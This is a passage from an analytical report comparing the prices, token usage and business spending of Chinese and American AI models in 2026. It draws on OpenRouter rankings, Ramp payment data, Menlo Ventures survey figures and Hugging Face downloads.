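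DeepSeek responded two days later, on September 10, by replacing V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash, priced off-peak at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Chinese labs have also been reducing the number of tokens their models need. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, uses nearly half as many tokens per attempt on agent tests as before and costs 58 percent less per task, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

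Ramp's effective price, the average that American businesses on its platform pay per million tokens, fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports another drop of 21 percent in the month before November 11. These averages are far below list prices because so much of the input is cached. At Opus 5's rates, Dubach's tokens would average just under 90 cents per million. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that businesses paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens for Anthropic's models and 48 cents for OpenAI's in September.

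Kharazian told Roytburg that the decline reflected both sellers being forced to cut prices and customers moving to cheaper models. Few businesses in the data were buying Chinese models, so Chinese competition could have lowered the average price only by pushing American sellers to charge less. American labs were also competing hard with one another, and Kharazian expects the rise of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to bring prices down further.

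### The gap by December

The gap in output prices narrowed most for small models. The table compares July list prices with the latest ones, using DeepSeek's off-peak rates.

| Models compared | July 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's Flash model | $6 and $0.28 (21 times) | $1.20 and $0.60 (2 times) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $30 and $0.87 (34 times) | $20 and $1.98 (10 times) |
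| Claude Fable and Kimi K3 | $50 and $15 (3.3 times) | $40 and $15 (2.7 times) |

Output from Luna costs the same as output from V4.1 Flash at DeepSeek's peak rate. The newest small American models may be even cheaper. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* lists GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 at about 50 cents, although some of the article's other prices came from an AI chatbot.

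Cached input changes two of these comparisons. Fable 5.2 charges $0.20 per million tokens of cached input, less than K3's $0.30. If Fable used as many tokens as K3 did in Dubach's session, it would cost about $12, or 1.6 times as much as K3, before any fee for storing the text in the cache. Among the small models, however, the cached price favors V4.1 Flash, which charges $0.003 per million tokens compared with GPT-5.6 Luna's $0.02. Luna would cost about two and a half times as much as V4.1 Flash for that session.

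A company with a large volume of routine work, few errors to repair and plenty of repeated text can still save a lot with DeepSeek, especially through a cheaper host. The Chinese advantage is much less secure when the buyer pays for results of a given quality. On November 17, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol made up most of the "Pareto frontier" for cost per task, the set of models that no rival beats on both score and cost. Along most of that frontier, an American model was the cheapest way to reach a given score.

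## Token share on OpenRouter

Developers on OpenRouter can easily try a cheaper model, so a price advantage should show up there early. XTB gives two figures for switching, and how much they prove depends on who OpenRouter's customers are and what OpenRouter counts.

### Who uses OpenRouter and how it counts

OpenRouter passes each request from its customers' software to a company that runs the chosen model, and keeps a fee that Asplund estimates at about 5 percent. *The State of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports that OpenRouter serves more than 5 million developers and offers over 300 models. Staff from a16z and OpenRouter also worked together on the most detailed public study of the platform, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, concentrating on the thirteen months to November 2025.

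More than half of the use came from outside the United States. English accounted for 83 percent of tokens and simplified Chinese for 5 percent, so users in China probably contributed little to the rise of Chinese models that year. Programming grew from 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. By contrast, roleplay, casual chat and other entertainment often made up over two-thirds of DeepSeek's traffic. These breakdowns by subject are based on a sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts, from customers who had agreed to share data.

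OpenRouter's public ranking counts the tokens in each prompt and in the model's answer, including any hidden reasoning. By late 2025 the average request had more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so the ranking mostly measures input. The total also includes cached text, so an agent that sends the same 20,000 tokens of code in 50 requests adds a million tokens to the model's count. In September 2026, cached text made up about 90 percent of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's volume, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

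OpenRouter's *Data API* describes two further limits. Makers split text into tokens differently, so the same document can count for more with one model than with another, and OpenRouter warns against direct comparisons between makers. The public data also leave out private models and "zero-data-retention" traffic, where the company running the model keeps no copy of the text. Companies with sensitive data are the most likely to ask for zero retention, so the rankings probably underrepresent them.

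### The rise to July 2026

News reports quote two different Chinese shares, one for all of OpenRouter's users and one for American companies alone.

Chinese open-weight models accounted for as little as 1.2 percent of all users' weekly tokens in late 2024. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the models' share averaged 13 percent over the following year and reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks, with most of the growth in the second half of 2025. XTB's estimate of 5–10 percent for early 2025 is consistent with this growth, but Asplund's estimate of about 2 percent for mid-2025 looks too low.

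*Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 61 percent of the tokens used by the platform's ten most-used models (5.3 trillion out of 8.7 trillion). That figure excluded models below tenth place. Using OpenRouter's daily data, Journal du Net dated the lasting Chinese lead over American models to about March 19 and found that Chinese models reached nearly two-thirds of all tokens in July. This supports XTB's figure of about 60 percent by mid-2026. Free Chinese models made up only about 10 percent of traffic, so free access doesn't explain the rise.

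Chinese models accounted for 4.5 percent of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, according to a CNBC report quoted in Human Progress' *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies*. Their share averaged 11 percent over the twelve months before February 8, 2026, stayed above 30 percent every week after that date, and peaked at 46 percent. The Decoder wrongly reported the 30 and 46 percent figures as shares of all OpenRouter traffic.

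Later in July, other outlets published much higher figures for Chinese models' share of American companies' token usage. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg for a share of roughly 60 percent and the financial site GuruFocus for 63 percent in the first week of July. Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) gives 58 percent by mid-July and calls it a record. That would not be a record if the share had reached 63 percent two weeks earlier, so the figures probably come from different methods or different sets of companies. OpenRouter's own study located customers by billing address, which can assign a multinational's entire traffic to one country. All the sources report a steep rise from under 10 percent a year earlier, but the exact level in July is less certain, somewhere between CNBC's peak and GuruFocus's 63 percent.

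### Which models lead

The Chinese models at the top of the ranking are mostly the cheap ones. In the week to May 10, a free preview of Tencent's Hy3 came first for the second week running and Kimi K2.6 came second, 陳 reported in *單週狂飆7.5%！全球AI大模型調用量連三週走漲 騰訊這款模型蟬聯冠軍 中國規模是美國2.11倍*. This ranking is hard to reconcile with Demarais's claim, published the same week, that K2.6 had been the most widely used AI in the world for two weeks. By mid-June, the top three were DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M3 and MiMo-V2.5, from the phone maker Xiaomi, Digital Today reported.

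Kimi K3's launch on July 16 barely affected the top of OpenRouter's ranking. From July 20 to 26, MiMo-V2.5 led with 10.5 trillion tokens, followed by DeepSeek V4 Flash, Tencent's Hy3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to 聯合新聞網's *前九榜單剩輝達一家美廠！陸大模型周調用量達美國14倍 連13周超美*. The same five models led in early August. By then K3 was first on Hugging Face with 968,000 downloads, Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* reported. Minevich includes Kimi in July's top five, but it is in neither the July 20 to 26 list nor the one Axios published the week K3 launched. K3 is also not among the leaders named in the weekly reports from September to the end of November.

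Kimi K3 is the model commentators cite most often as proof of China's success, but it has contributed little to the token counts they cite alongside it. Its price is a likely reason, since even the far cheaper V4 Pro ranked only fifth.

Cheap American models can also reach the top. From September 7 to 13, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the most-used model, with 18.2 trillion tokens, six weeks after OpenAI had cut its price by 80 percent. Journal du Net's observation that OpenAI never came first refers to monthly totals for each maker, up to August. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on September 10, and it processed about a trillion tokens in its first 24 hours, according to Yicai Global. V4.1 Flash ranked first in the two weeks after Luna's.

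DeepSeek lost the lead for a week, regained it in the week of October 5 to 11, when V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens, and kept it every week through November 29. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that a newer version, V4.1-Flash-1017, came first from October 19 to 25 with 33.6 trillion. It reached 100 trillion in the week of November 23 to 29, according to *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通. Tencent's Hy4 flash was second that week with 26.6 trillion.

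### Why the totals don't add up

The Global Times reported a total of 172 trillion tokens for October 5 to 11, including 86.74 trillion processed by Chinese models and 18.97 trillion by American models. The remaining 66 trillion is far more than models from Europe or elsewhere could account for.

The country figures cover only the nine most-used models. Yicai Global says this about its figures from two weeks later, and the earlier week's numbers are consistent with it. The top five models, all Chinese, add up to 81.82 trillion tokens, which leaves 4.92 trillion for other Chinese models. That is consistent with one Chinese model in ninth place, just below Claude Opus 5.5, which was eighth with 5.02 trillion. The missing 66 trillion tokens belong to models from all countries ranked tenth or lower. Several outlets took these weekly figures from one Chinese newspaper, National Business Daily,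 so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The table follows the series to the latest week. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) gives the figures for November 2 to 8, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives those for November 16 to 22. The last column divides the listed Chinese models' tokens by the platform's total, so it is a minimum for the Chinese share.

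| Week in 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Listed Chinese models | Listed American models | Chinese share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 4–10 | 25.7 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 31% |
| July 20–26 | 58 | 33 | 2.3 | 57% |
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48% |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 50% |
| October 19–25 | 188 | 93.5 | 22.5 | 50% |
| November 2–8 | 210 | 116 | not reported | 55% |
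| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 53% |
| November 23–29 | 252 | 165.9 | 13.9 | 66% |

凤凰网 presents the 55 percent for November 2 to 8 as the Chinese share of the whole platform. It is probably a minimum, because the 116 trillion tokens it is based on are in line with the top-nine figures for the following weeks. In the latest week, in late November, Chinese models had at least 66 percent of all tokens, and would have had 94 percent if every unlisted model were Chinese. In July, the minimum was 57 percent, while Journal du Net's fuller count gave nearly two-thirds. If the mix of unlisted models was similar in late November, the Chinese share was a little above 70 percent.

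The ratio of Chinese to American tokens is much less reliable, because it jumps whenever a model enters or leaves the top nine. In late July, two Claude models dropped off the list, leaving a free Nvidia model as the only American one, and the American total fell by 68 percent in a week. The headline that Chinese use was 14 times American use was based on this total, which excluded all use of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

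Anonymous models add another uncertainty. Space Bunny Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on September 23 and processed nearly 14 trillion tokens by the end of that week, ranking third. Some testers suspected that the Chinese company MiniMax had built it, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this when China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) appeared. Counting it as Chinese would have raised that week's Chinese total from 62 trillion tokens to about 76 trillion.

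The platform totals reported between August and October also differ, mostly because usage grew. Asplund's 250 trillion tokens a month is about 57 trillion a week, which matches the total for late July. Journal du Net's more than 380 trillion for August is about 86 trillion a week, between the July and September totals. Minevich's "20 trillion tokens a week", published on August 21, was out of date because the platform had passed that level by May.

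Use of American models on OpenRouter grew by more than 90% in a year, even as their share fell sharply. In the week ended November 24, 2025, all the models on the platform together processed 7.18 trillion tokens. A year later, the American models in the top nine alone processed 13.9 trillion. Some customers have switched from American to Chinese models, but most of the Chinese volume is new use of AI.

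Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter is increasingly concentrated in one company, DeepSeek. Its models had 18 to 24 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the summer. In the last week of November, its two models in the top nine had 45 percent, while the other Chinese models in the top nine had a combined 21 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 added 35 trillion tokens that week, out of total growth of 42 trillion.

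### From one marketplace to the world

OpenRouter's data would support XTB's claim about global token volume if the platform's customers resembled AI users in general. Aubakirova and colleagues say the platform gives a representative view of how people use language models, but they acknowledge that much enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems fall outside the data.

OpenRouter probably overstates the Chinese share, partly because many large buyers of American models bypass it. A company that uses only Claude has little reason to pay a marketplace's fee. The fee makes more sense for a developer who wants to compare prices and switch models often. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 people in charge of AI at American companies. According to 凤凰网, the survey found that open-weight models from all countries accounted for 19 percent of the tokens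 these companies use. Even if all of those models were Chinese, their share would be about a third of what Bloomberg reported for American companies on OpenRouter.

Agents also inflate the count. They use 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, seven times as many as people use directly, according to Menlo's data. Customers have less reason to limit how often an agent rereads text when each reading costs almost nothing. In September, cached text for V4.1 Flash cost about 0.6 cents per million tokens. If 90 percent of the 100 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's record week were cached, those 90 trillion would have cost roughly $540,000 at that price. The same money would buy 2.7 trillion cached tokens from Claude Fable 5.2. American models still lead in spending on OpenRouter, according to Yicai Global.

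The 2025 study offers some evidence against the idea that low prices drive use. Models on the platform priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, and many very cheap models had few users. But that comparison mixes strong models with weak ones, so it doesn't show how customers respond when a model that already suits their work becomes cheaper. The study also found signs that people used cheap, capable models for more tasks, with longer inputs and more repeated attempts. Luna's rise after its price cut fits that pattern.

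Other gaps in the data, such as the omission of self-hosted models, hide some use of Chinese models. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that users are most likely to host small models themselves, so total use of small models may have grown even while their share on the platform fell. Some startups already host Chinese models themselves, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

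Chinese makers also have direct customers. In early November, DeepSeek reported that its own agent software, DeepSeek Harness, was using about 92 trillion tokens a day. That is around 640 trillion a week, three times the volume of all models on OpenRouter combined at the time. With 1.54 million daily users, it averages 60 million tokens per user per day, or a little over four sessions like the one Dubach logged with K3. That average is high but possible for people who leave coding agents running.

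Google's direct business shows how much American use is missing from OpenRouter's data. Google's *Q4 earnings call* reported that customers were sending its own models more than 10 billion tokens a minute through its API around the end of 2025, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. That is about 100 trillion tokens a week, or 14 times OpenRouter's total in late November 2025, and it doesn't include the Gemini app or Google Search. OpenRouter has since grown to 252 trillion a week, but if Google's API had kept growing at the same rate for three more quarters, it would still have been larger, at about 290 trillion a week by autumn 2026.

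XTB describes OpenRouter's token volume as global, but OpenRouter is only one marketplace. The Global Times likewise describes the October total as tokens processed by AI models "worldwide", and 經濟通 calls the November figure the global total. Yicai Global reports the same weekly rankings but warns readers not to equate them with global market share. DeepSeek's direct traffic is large enough that Chinese models might lead worldwide too, but their share of OpenRouter's tokens can't show whether they do.

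## Companies and money

XTB claimed that companies weighing costs, as well as developers, were choosing Chinese models. Two American datasets, Ramp's payment records and Menlo Ventures' survey, are better evidence on this than OpenRouter's token counts, which can't settle it. Chinese models look far less popular in both than on OpenRouter, although Menlo's survey is also the source of one of the most quoted figures in their favour.

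### How many companies pay

Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) explains that Ramp counts payments by corporate card and invoice. Ramp treats payments to model-serving platforms as an imperfect proxy for using open or Chinese models. In January 2026, 4.5 percent of the businesses that spent money on AI paid such a platform. The share was 5.8 percent in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), and 6.4 percent by August.

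These percentages leave out businesses that buy no AI, while Ramp's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI include them. About 55 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in August, so both can be put on the same footing:

| Paid in August 2026 | Share of AI-spending businesses | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 79% | 43.8% |
| OpenAI | about 72% | 39.8% |
| Any model-serving platform | 6.4% | 3.6% |

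On either basis, Anthropic had about 12 times as many paying businesses as all the platforms combined. Comparing 43.8 percent with 6.4 percent mixes the two bases and makes the ratio look like seven to one.

The platforms are also growing more slowly than SpaceXAI, the newest American competitor. They gained roughly one percent of all businesses from January to August. Kharazian reports that SpaceXAI gained 2.2 percentage points in October alone and reached 6.3 percent.

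Ramp's proxy both overcounts and undercounts. The platforms also sell closed models, so Ramp thinks the true figure is probably lower than 6.4 percent. But the proxy misses self-hosted models, direct purchases from Chinese makers and Chinese models inside other products. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, has acknowledged that it built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网. A business that pays for Cursor may therefore use a Chinese model without paying a platform.

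凤凰网 also cites a much higher estimate, from a March report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that about 80 percent of American AI startups use Chinese open models. Both figures can be right, because AI startups are a tiny part of American business and are better able than most companies to run models themselves. But the 80 percent figure is weak evidence about companies in general.

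### Addition or replacement

Most companies that pay for a platform also pay the American labs. In June, 93.2 percent of platform customers paid Anthropic, 85.8 percent paid OpenAI, and 96.4 percent paid at least one of the two. They were more likely to pay each lab than AI buyers in general. If companies were joining platforms to leave Anthropic and OpenAI, platform customers should be less likely to pay those labs.

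The median platform customer spent $248 per employee on AI in June, 21 percent more than in May and about 23 times the $10.59 for the median business that spends on AI. Platform customers' total spending isn't falling, which suggests they are adding a supplier rather than replacing one. Ramp concludes that cheaper models may help these companies do more with AI.

The spending figures don't show that platforms caused the increase. A company with a large AI bill has the most reason to look for cheaper models, so the high spending may have come first. A count of paying customers also doesn't change when a customer spends less but keeps its account.

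That count can miss large shifts in which models a company uses. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers and moved routine work, such as code review and summarising documents, away from OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models. 凤凰网 reports that Coinbase's AI spending fell by nearly half while its token use kept growing. If Coinbase still buys Claude for harder work, it counts as one Anthropic customer, just as before.

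Lindy, a startup in San Francisco with 25 employees, replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default model in June, after its monthly bill for model access had grown larger than its payroll. Lindy says the cost of running its models fell by about 95 percent, with no drop in the success rate. Judging by Ramp's data, such replacements were still too few or too small to reduce the number of businesses paying the American labs.

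### What Menlo found

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) examines how companies divide their spending. For the report, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers between September 8 and 26. Together they were responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026). That averages about $10 million each, so the survey mostly reflects large buyers, while Ramp's counts weight small and large firms equally.

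Chinese models accounted for 89 percent of these companies' spending on open models. Kimi had 61 percent, followed by DeepSeek with 15 percent, Z.ai's GLM with 11 percent and Alibaba's Qwen with 3 percent, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Meta's Llama, the leading American open model, had 7 percent. Open models from all countries made up only 4 percent of spending on models, but they processed 19 percent of the tokens.

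Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if closed models appear to be winning. Its report gives Anthropic 55 percent of companies' API spending, up from 40 percent a year earlier, and OpenAI 31 percent. An earlier survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI first with about 56 percent of model spending, and Anthropic was projected to have about 18 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

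Some of that difference arises because the a16z survey was older, covered 100 technology chiefs at very large companies, and measured all spending on models rather than API spending alone. The two investors agree about open models. More than a third of the companies in a16z's survey preferred closed models, and the preference was growing. The technology chiefs gave faster improvement, data security and a shortage of in-house AI staff as reasons.

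### From tokens to dollars

Menlo's 19 percent of tokens and 4 percent of spending are consistent once price is taken into account. Companies paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. The spending share of open models is therefore:

(open token share × open price) ÷ (open token share × open price + closed token share × closed price)

For an average million tokens, the calculation is:

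| Models | Share of tokens | Price per million | Cost | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 19% | $0.13 | $0.025 | 4% |
| Closed | 81% | $0.70 | $0.567 | 96% |

Open models receive 4 percent of all model spending, and Chinese models receive 89 percent of that, or about 3.6 percent of the total. Ramp's 3.6 percent is a share of businesses, not spending, and the match is a coincidence. At these prices, open models would need about 84 percent of all tokens to receive half of the spending.

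Chinese models account for most of what American companies spend on open models, but those companies spend very little on open models. The same survey can therefore be used to support opposite headlines. IT之家's *Menlo Ventures报告：中国AI模型占全球开源模型企业支出89%* (2026) reported the 89 percent without the 4 percent, and described it as a share of global spending although the survey was American. A sceptic could similarly quote the 3.6 percent and leave out the 19 percent.

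OpenRouter's data show a similar gap between use and spending. Anthropic had about 12 percent of the platform's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to an August commentary in Fortune (2026). Between early January and mid-November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold while spending grew 7.6-fold, so the average price per paid token fell by 83 percent (UA.News, *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, 2026).

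Open models' share of tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent between September 2025 and September 2026, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent because their prices fell faster than those of closed models. Companies used 22.5 times as many open-model tokens and 12.1 times as many closed-model tokens as a year earlier, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). The average open-model price fell from $0.45 to $0.13 per million tokens, so spending on open models grew only about 6.5-fold. The 2025 shares imply that closed models then cost about $0.87 per million tokens. Their price has since fallen by only about a fifth, so spending on them grew nearly tenfold.

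The rise to 19 percent also just brings open models back to their 2024 share. Menlo's 2025 survey found that this share had fallen from 19 to 11 percent in a year, and that Chinese open models made up just 1 percent of companies' API use, according to *Executive Summary*, an online digest of AI market data. The larger change is among open models, where Chinese models went from about a tenth of use in 2025 to nearly nine-tenths of spending in 2026. They gained market share mostly at the expense of other open models.

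Kimi's lead also depends on measuring spending rather than tokens. DeepSeek processes far more tokens on OpenRouter. K3 would cost about $0.53 per million tokens in a session like Dubach's, four times Menlo's average for open models. If companies paid that price for all their Kimi use, about 15 percent of open-model tokens would account for 61 percent of open-model spending. Kimi's true token share is probably higher because its older models cost less. The customers also differ, since Menlo surveyed large companies and OpenRouter serves many individual developers.

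### Who gets paid

财联社's headline says that nearly 90 percent of American companies' bills for open models go to Chinese companies. Menlo's figure is for spending on Chinese models, much of which goes to whoever runs them. Lindy, for example, pays Atlas Cloud for the computing to run DeepSeek V4, and DeepSeek charges no licence fee for the model.

A rough estimate suggests that Moonshot receives well under half of what companies spend on Kimi. Menlo puts the use of open models at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At $0.13 per million, that comes to about $4.5 billion a year, of which Kimi's 61 percent would be $2.8 billion. Moonshot's revenue from all its customers had only just passed an annual rate of $1 billion in August, according to 凤凰网. The comparison is loose because Moonshot was growing quickly and the estimate assumes that Menlo's token and spending figures cover the same buyers.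 Moonshot has tried to get more, asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from hosting K3, Nolan reports.

Other hosts also take much of Z.ai's business. On September 16, eight companies sold its GLM-5 model through OpenRouter, some for less than Z.ai charged. Over 24 hours, hosts other than Z.ai processed 75 percent of the model's tokens, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*.

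Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $105 billion a year in September. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax were together earning about $11 billion from AI, including sales in China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for about $4 billion of that.

A company with low revenue can still charge profitable prices. Nolan reports that DeepSeek's gross margin on API sales was 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026, even though the company lost money overall. Its revenue has also grown quickly. By the end of September, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, more than it had taken in from January to July.

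### Sales the American labs lose

Someone who thinks China is winning can reply that spending share understates how much a cheap product hurts expensive ones. When Lindy cut its costs by 95 percent, it replaced every $100 of spending on Claude with about $5 for running a Chinese model. In Menlo's figures, the $5 counts as spending on open models, but the $95 Lindy saved doesn't appear.

Menlo's prices put an upper limit on these lost sales. If companies had bought all their open-model tokens at the average closed price, they would have spent about $24 billion a year instead of $4.5 billion, and revenue from closed models would have been about 23 percent higher. The real loss must be much smaller, because companies would use far fewer tokens at more than five times the price. Ramp's finding that platform customers mostly add suppliers also suggests a smaller loss.

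Competition can cost the American labs money even if no customers switch. Closed models account for 96 percent of spending, so a price cut of about 4 percent across all of them would cost their makers as much as companies now spend on open models. In its letter on the June data, Ramp argued that the lack of broad price cuts was consistent with American labs not losing much business. By that reasoning, the American price cuts that began on July 30 are some evidence of competitive pressure, although they probably had other causes too.

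The labs' revenue has kept growing so far, though any sales they have lost would have slowed that growth. Menlo estimates that by September 2026 companies were spending $122.7 billion a year with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or 69 percent of all business spending on generative AI. A year earlier, the three had half of a $33 billion market, or about $16.5 billion. These totals include both API use and applications such as coding assistants.

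Ramp's monthly data are less encouraging for the labs. Its customers bought more tokens in August and September, but their spending barely grew in either month. In October, spending rose by 2.1 percent for OpenAI and 0.5 percent for Anthropic. Kharazian attributes the slow growth mainly to lower prices for frontier models, along with more efficient models at every level. He also hears from businesses that customers have the stronger negotiating position and can win discounts, so long contracts offer the labs little protection.

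### A few large buyers

Which companies switch matters more than how many do, because among Ramp's customers, 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, the median business in this top 1 percent spent $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median business overall spent $16.32.

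If a representative tenth of these top customers moved half of their spending to Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose 4 percent of their revenue from Ramp's customers. Only 0.1 percent of businesses would have moved any spending, and all of them would still count as paying the American labs. Ramp's adoption figures could therefore stay almost the same while the labs lost meaningful revenue.

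The biggest spenders have strong reasons to look for savings, and many have the engineers to find them. But the typical platform customer isn't a top spender. It spent $248 per employee in June, far above the norm but well below the $801 that the median business in the top 10 percent spent in October. The number of top spenders that use platforms would therefore be a better measure of the threat to the American labs than the 6.4 percent figure.

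Most of the money still goes to the most capable American models. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra made up 69.5 percent of spending in October, up from 67.7 percent a month earlier. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and their spending had fallen from its summer peak.

The growth is coming from customer support, whose share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian thinks this work suits cheaper, faster models, which gives Chinese makers an opening. They would have to compete there with the small American models that became much cheaper over the summer.

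## Open weights as a way to spread a model

American companies spend little on Chinese models, and some of that money never reaches the Chinese labs because anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without buying access from its maker. XTB counts this openness among China's strengths, but whether it is one depends on what the labs gain by giving their models away.

### How the strategy works

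When a lab publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own computers and sell access to it. The model then reaches customers the lab couldn't serve itself, some of whom adapt it or build products on it. The lab tries to earn money from sources such as its own API, licence fees or a cloud service.

Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days of launching K3, so it needed other companies' computers more than most developers did. Kyle Chan told Krywko that releasing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other firms had built, while Moonshot continued to sell its API and subscriptions. He expected large platforms such as Databricks, which sells data software to companies, to offer K3. Databricks now has terms of use for the Kimi models it sells through its own service.

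Openness also made Moonshot known in the United States, where almost nobody had heard of it until programmers took up its open models. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. Open weights also let customers who distrust a Chinese supplier get its models from another company. NPR's *American AI is expensive* (2026) reports that many users rent Chinese models from hosting companies so that their data stays in the United States.

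Alibaba has a more direct way to profit, because it runs China's leading cloud business. According to 凤凰网, its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that Qwen is open and that Alibaba makes money when people train, develop and run models on its infrastructure. Alibaba has also tried keeping its most advanced Qwen model exclusive to its cloud. Moonshot has no cloud business of that size, so it has to find income elsewhere.

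### Why Chinese officials and labs favour it

Chinese leaders present openness as a service to the world. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Premier Li Qiang had said a year earlier that China was willing to share its technologies with other countries.

Luong (2026) gives more self-interested reasons in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In her account, China came late to advanced AI and was short of computing power, so it wanted the widest possible use of AI with the least dependence on foreign software. The government's 2017 AI plan already promoted open-source platforms, and local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have since invested millions in open-source AI. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this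 approach or was forced into it.

The labs release their weights partly for practical reasons. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) explains that outside hosts reduce the load on a lab's scarce chips, and that many customers will still pay the maker for managed access, customisation and support. Some founders also say they can wait for profit. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, told staff in an internal letter that the company was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across all intellectual work) rather than short-term earnings from applications.

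Luong argues that openness strengthens China through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, labs and developers build on each other's published models, then publish improved versions for others to build on. DeepSeek, for instance, trained a version of Qwen on the output of its own R1 model, and ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to caption videos. In the physical loop, factories, logistics firms and robot makers use cheap open models and collect data that isn't available on the internet. Developers use this data to train better models, which more factories can then use.

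There is good evidence for the digital loop, but developers don't get all the improvements back. A company that adapts Qwen to its private documents has no obligation to publish the result, and Alibaba learns little from it. The physical loop is closer to a forecast. Luong's example is a plant in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that AI helped the factory, but not that the factory helped improve a model. She also quotes Tang's complaint that China's high-quality data are "fragmented and scattered", which would slow the loop.

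### Downloads and derived models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most complete count of open-model use. It tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026 and assigns each to the country where its maker is headquartered. The report grew out of a campaign for stronger American open models, and a large Chinese lead helps justify that campaign, but the data are public or come from Hugging Face.

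Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads at the end of July 2025. By the start of August they were 23 million ahead, and by March 2026 the gap had grown to 428 million:

| Cumulative downloads | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| American models | 177 million | 723 million |
| European models | 65 million | 163 million |

Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the figures up to July 10, 2025, close to the date of the crossover, but not from the later figures. Some of the growth since then may be automated traffic that the earlier filter would have removed.

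Alibaba accounts for most of the Chinese lead. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82 percent of the Chinese total. All other Chinese model families together had roughly 210 million, less than a third of the American figure.

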